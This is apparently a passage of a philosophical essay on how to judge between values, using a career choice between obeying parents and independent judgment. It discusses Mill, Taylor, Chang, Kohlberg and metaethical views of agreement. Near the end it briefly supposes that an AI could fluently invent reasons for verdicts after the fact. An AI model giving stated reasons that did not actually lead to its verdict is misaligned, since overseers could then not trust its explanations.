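The result of Mill's test depends on how people came to have both experiences. Suppose 1,000 women start out doing as their parents wish. The 300 who are least happy doing so begin to weigh their parents' wishes alongside their own judgment, and 270 of them prefer it. Mill's test counts only these 300 women, because only they have tried both, so the result is 90% in favor of weighing. But if the other 700 had also tried it, perhaps only 280 of them would have preferred it. In that case, 550 of the 1,000 women, or 55%, would prefer it.

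People who moved in the opposite direction, such as those who gave up an independent life to join a strict religious community, also know both values and may well prefer obedience. A better panel would include people who changed for reasons other than dissatisfaction, such as women who had meant to follow their parents' wishes but whose parents died before they could.

Experience can also distort a person's judgment. A woman whose parents stopped speaking to her when she chose her own career has a strong motive to believe the choice was worth it. So does a woman who gave up music for the family firm. Mill acknowledged that some people who begin with noble tastes later sink into indolence and selfishness, but he argued that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. That may be true of someone too tired after work to read. But anyone can use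 the same argument to dismiss experienced people who disagree. For example, a defender of obedience could say that independent women have lost their capacity for family loyalty.

Researchers could choose judges for their wisdom instead, but they would first have to know who is wise. If they pick people whose values impress them, the panel will tend to repeat the researchers' own values. If they pick people with a good record of predicting how their friends' careers would turn out, those people may foresee that a young lawyer will be miserable without knowing whether her misery matters more than her parents' disappointment. Klingefjord and colleagues avoided defining experts in advance by letting participants' votes raise some values above others, so the winning values have only as much authority as those votes.

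### An argument about the change itself

Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, criticises Mill for relying on what competent judges happen to prefer. A hopelessly addicted smoker can't help wanting to smoke, but that doesn't show that she ought to. Taylor distinguishes ordinary wants from goals that people see as having a claim on them. Nothing has gone wrong if he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, but something has gone wrong with a mother who stops caring whether her children are safe.

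Taylor thinks arguing about values can be worthwhile. It seems pointless because people expect a proof from premises that everyone must accept, and no such proof will move someone who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects the premises. But people's views are often confused or incomplete, so an argument can start from what someone already accepts and show her that she can't keep the rest of her view once she sees it clearly. This doesn't require a neutral standard for scoring the two views separately, because the argument only has to show that moving from one to the other is a gain.

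Two of Taylor's examples come from the history of science. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves without a mover, and they knew they could not explain what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia solved this problem and also explained why Aristotle's followers could not solve it, since continued motion needs no mover. In the second example, older scholars wanted to understand humanity's place in a meaningful order and considered practical control over nature a minor matter, so they had not seen a problem in their own view. After modern physics gave people far more control than the older view allowed for, defenders of the older view could no longer ignore this success.

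Taylor thinks the most common argument in everyday life is more direct. The change itself removes an error, such as a contradiction, a confusion, or the neglect of something relevant. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and vaguely assumes that love and resentment can't go together. When he sees that they can, he realises that he does love her. Pete, an eldest son, screams at his parents and feels cheated, because he half-believes that the eldest child is owed more. He would never have defended that idea openly, and he gives it up once he recognises it. Joe and Pete trust their new views because they reached them by removing an error.

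An argument of this kind can show that it is better for the career chooser to weigh her parents' wishes than to obey them, though some third value may be better still. Because the argument is addressed to people who hold the old view, it suggests a different panel from Mill's, in which the most informative raters would be those who still believe in obedience. If they read her story and admit that it corrects a mistake of their own, that is much stronger evidence than approval from people who already favor independence.

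### The same change in reverse

Taylor adds that when a change is a real gain, nobody can tell an equally plausible story about the reverse change. The career chooser's story seems to meet this condition at first. Suppose she has assumed that loving her parents means doing what they ask, much as Joe assumed that love excludes resentment. She then notices that she has never thought her brother unloving for ignoring their parents' advice. Once she separates love from obedience, she can take her parents' wishes seriously without treating them as orders.

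Now suppose another woman starts out weighing her parents' wishes alongside her own judgment. She comes to see that what she calls her own judgment is mostly her classmates' opinion of which jobs are impressive, and that her parents have often understood her better than she has understood herself. She decides to do what they wish. She too has corrected an error, and a good writer could make her story just as moving. But her error was about how much her parents' opinion is worth, so correcting it gives her a reason to give their opinion more weight, not to obey them in everything. She would presumably still refuse if they urged something she knew to be disastrous.

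Someone who keeps a promise only when the benefits outweigh the costs has misunderstood what a promise is. In a different reverse story, the second woman decides that she has made the same mistake about her parents, by treating her duty to them as one consideration among several. If children do owe their parents obedience about careers, she has corrected a serious error. But the two sides disagree about whether they do, so nobody can call her change a correction without taking a side.

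Similarly, the original story gives a reason to change only to someone who had confused love with obedience. A daughter who obeys because she believes God commands it may not be confused about love.

People can also be wrong in thinking they have removed an error. New members of a cult, for example, often report that their confusion has lifted. Taylor's argument requires that the change remove an actual error, and a person can feel clearer without having removed one. Agreement could help here, since people with no stake in the outcome may notice a mistake that the person has missed.

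Taylor accepts that reason may fail to settle some disputes, especially between very different cultures. His hardest example is a community where a family's honor can require men to kill a female relative. He thinks argument becomes possible there once people see their own society as one among many, because they can then ask what true honor requires, but argument alone may not bring them to that point.

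### When neither value is better

Perhaps neither value is better. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

In her simplest example, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But she may add whipped cream, find that the pie has definitely improved, and still think it tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet. So the sorbet and the original pie were not equal. Chang thinks careers in law and philosophy can be related in the same way. A somewhat higher salary would improve the legal career without making it the better choice overall.

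Other philosophers explain such cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz considers a legal and a musical career incommensurable, and Chang's term for such a relation is "incomparable", meaning that no positive comparison between the options is true. Chang denies that good careers are related in this way. One of her arguments, applied to careers, starts with a dreadful philosophy job that is clearly worse than a good law job. We then improve the philosophy job in tiny steps until it is good. She argues that no tiny step could make two comparable jobs incomparable, so the two good jobs must be comparable too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this probably repeats an ancient fallacy. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap.

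Whichever explanation is right, a panel forced to choose will split even when neither option is better. Chang mostly compares options rather than values, but raters could compare how wise it is to follow each of two values in a particular choice. The table shows what raters might do in three situations. The last column supposes that researchers slightly improve the value of obedience by changing it to "do what my parents wish, after telling them honestly what I want".

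| What raters think | Forced to choose | Allowed to answer "neither is wiser" | Forced to choose after the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are sure of each value | Even split | Few choose "neither" | Little change |
| The values are exactly equal | Roughly even split | Most choose "neither" | Nearly all choose obedience |
| The values are on a par | Any split | Most choose "neither" | Little change |

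When values are on a par, the split could be lopsided because raters decide by something else, such as how they have chosen to live. Chang thinks that when a person's reasons leave two options on a par, she can create a new reason for herself by committing to one of them, as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause. If one woman commits herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and another to the financial security of law, they may then have most reason to follow different careers. A person can also drift into a career, for example to please her parents without having committed herself to honoring them. Chang considers drifting rational too.

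If the two values are on a par and 70% of raters have committed themselves to independence, about 70% might call weighing wiser. That majority would reflect the raters' own commitments. It would give the career chooser no reason to follow them, because on Chang's account a person's commitment creates reasons only for that person.

### A value that includes both

*All Things Considered* (Chang 2004) explains how people can reach an overall verdict when different values favor different options. Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between an original applicant who writes unclearly and a less original one who writes slightly more clearly. Originality and clarity are both parts of philosophical promise, and philosophical promise determines how much each of them counts. Chang believes a more comprehensive value like this usually lies behind overall judgments, even if it has no name. For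 example, two secretaries in 1950 could agree that one boss behaved worse than another without having the term "sexual harassment" for what they were judging.

For the career chooser, the comprehensive value might be something like being a good daughter while leading her own life. It could give her parents' wishes a lot of weight if they will depend on her income, and very little if they just want something to boast about. The moral graph's definition of "wiser" allows this kind of balancing. But a value that includes both obedience and independence won't always lead to a compromise. If her father is dying and asks her to run the shop for one last summer, following that value may simply mean obeying him.

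Chang acknowledges the worry that philosophers could invent comprehensive values whenever they need them. Nobody would know how to rank a corkscrew's usefulness, an equation's beauty and the taste of sea urchin against each other, and making up weights for the three would not create a real value. If a comprehensive value is real, a person can get its weights wrong. The career chooser's value seems to pass that test, because most people would think she had made a mistake if she turned down work she loved just because her mother disliked the uniform.

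Chang admits that she can't say what holds such a value together, and compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle. Okapal criticises her arguments that rational choice needs these values in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. Even if Chang is right, people may agree that a comprehensive value exists but picture it differently. One person might picture a family that the daughter belongs to, and another the daughter's life, with her family as part of it. Both pictures include loyalty and independence but give them different weights, so the original disagreement becomes a disagreement about the comprehensive value.

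### Are later stages morally better?

Lawrence Kohlberg hoped to settle such disagreements with a theory of development. He argued in his 1971 paper "From Is to Ought" that later stages of moral reasoning are also morally more adequate. Cynthia Crysdale (1987) sets out and criticises his argument in *From "Is" to "Ought"*.

Societies plainly have different values, but Kohlberg first points out that this doesn't mean no principle or method could resolve their differences. He thought social scientists confused the two claims. He then argues that moral judgments have a distinctive form. They concern what people ought to do, regardless of what those people want, and they apply to everyone. Kohlberg claims that judgments have this form more fully at each later stage, so later stages are more adequate as morality, and that only principles of justice have it completely. At stage 6, people look for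 a decision that everyone involved could accept without knowing whose place they would have to take.

Kohlberg and Power write in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage* that the philosophical analysis of moral development must come before the research, which can then confirm or revise it. Kohlberg did not argue that later stages are better simply because they come later. People reliably rank only the lower stages in his order. Even if they ranked all the stages that way, he would still need the philosophical argument to show that later stages are morally better.

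The philosopher William Alston objected that the form of a moral belief cannot show that it is better than another. Someone who believes in the destiny of a master race can tell people what they ought to do just as firmly as someone who believes in justice. Kohlberg replied that nobody in his studies held such a belief as a universal principle, and that Hitler had said that might makes right. Crysdale answers that Kohlberg was merely relying on a consensus, and that Nazi doctrine did prescribe how all non-Jews should relate to all Jews.

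Crysdale also argues that moral judgments at every stage have the required form for the people who make them. A citizen at stage 4 who says that everyone must obey the law means everyone in her society. At later stages, "everyone" includes more people. That may well be moral progress, but Kohlberg needs a moral argument that outsiders count to show that it is, and he can't derive one from the form of the judgment.

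Crysdale's other main objection is that Kohlberg treats most moral disagreement as a difference in development. Some people simply hold opposed positions, and more education won't necessarily change the mind of the druggist who refuses to lower his price for Heinz's dying wife. Kohlberg also defended justice by arguing that nobody had proposed a satisfactory alternative, although Christian moral philosophers have long put love at the centre of ethics. According to Crysdale, Kohlberg later accepted that philosophical claims need a philosophical defence, which research can only complement.

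Kohlberg's idea of swapping places is still useful for the career chooser. It would expose the inconsistency of parents who demand obedience but would never have obeyed their own parents. But a mother who gave up her plans at 22 to please her parents, and has always been glad she did, could accept the rule "children should obey" both as a parent and as a child. Swapping places therefore can't show which of two consistent outlooks is better.

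### Realists, relativists and constructivists

What agreement shows also depends on what makes a moral judgment true. Moral realists believe that some moral judgments are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they can treat raters' judgments as evidence of which value is better. If 25 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 85% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, their majority will be right about 15% of the time. The level of agreement could be the same in both cases, so a realist needs some other reason to think that the raters are reliable. And if the raters all read the same slanted story or grew up with the same prejudice, their judgments aren't independent, and the majority may be little more reliable than a single rater.

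Disagreement doesn't refute realism, since people also disagree about ordinary facts. Some raters may be misinformed, self-interested or imagining a different family. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* argues that even purely personal differences in what people value don't by themselves undermine realism. There may also be several real values, some of them on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* points out that believing in many values doesn't commit anyone to relativism. Realists have more reason to worry when informed and careful people still disagree after correcting each other's mistakes, because realists then have to say that one side is missing something without being able to say what it is.

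A relativist believes that moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of a person or society. If one society's standards favor weighing and another's favor obedience, both societies can be right. Agreement within a society is good evidence of what its standards are, but people can misapply their own standards, as when a society that claims to value equality excludes women from its universities. Agreement between societies shows only that their standards overlap. Relativism is also little help to a woman choosing a career if her parents emigrated before she was born, because she has to decide which society's standards are hers.

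Constructivists believe that moral truths are whatever people would accept if they reasoned in the right way, for example with full information and without favoring themselves. They would care less about the size of a majority than about how people reached it. They might learn less from a panel that voted 95% for weighing after reading one flattering story than from one that voted 70% for it after hearing both stories and arguing about them. If people still disagreed at the end of an ideal discussion, a constructivist could conclude that either choice is acceptable. But people may disagree about the procedure too. Someone who believes in obedience could reasonably complain that letting every daughter judge for herself rules out his view from the start.

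### A judge who can't explain

If neither a vote nor an argument settles the matter, the career chooser could ask someone wise and do what they say, even if she can't follow their reasons. This isn't always foolish. An experienced firefighter may sense that a building is about to collapse before he can explain why, and anyone inside should leave at once. Some people may be as perceptive about families. If the career chooser is exhausted and angry with her parents, she may also have good reason to trust her grandmother's judgment over her own.

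But the firefighter finds out whether he was right. If the career chooser takes her grandmother's advice and is content, nobody learns how the other life would have gone, or whether contentment was the right aim. She also can't tell whether the advice still applies when her circumstances change. On Taylor's account, she may also make the better choice without seeing what was wrong with her old value, and then she will need her grandmother's advice again next time.

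*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an essay written for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, raises the same issue about advanced AI. It treats wisdom as a kind of intuition that reaches easily stated conclusions without easily explained reasons, so other people have to take it "on faith". The essay therefore recommends first building AI systems that reason carefully in steps people can check, and leaving overall moral judgments to people. It allows that people might later hand important decisions to a very wise AI, once they are confident they can trust it.

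That order is reasonable, especially while an AI's aims are in doubt. But reasoning that people can check still has to start from some moral intuitions, and people's are no easier to justify than an AI's. The essay also concedes that people often invent reasons for their intuitions afterwards. An AI could do the same more fluently, so its stated reasons would help only if they had actually led to its verdict.

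The career chooser's old value was to defer to her parents, and she may never have understood why they wanted her to be a lawyer. If she now rejects their wishes because a wise stranger tells her to, she is just deferring to someone else. She could instead treat an unexplained verdict, whether from her grandmother, a panel or an AI, as a reason to look again for something she has missed. Following the verdict makes more sense if the judge has often been right about similar choices and has nothing to gain. It also makes more sense if she can undo the decision later, and a year in the family firm is easier to undo than a medical degree.
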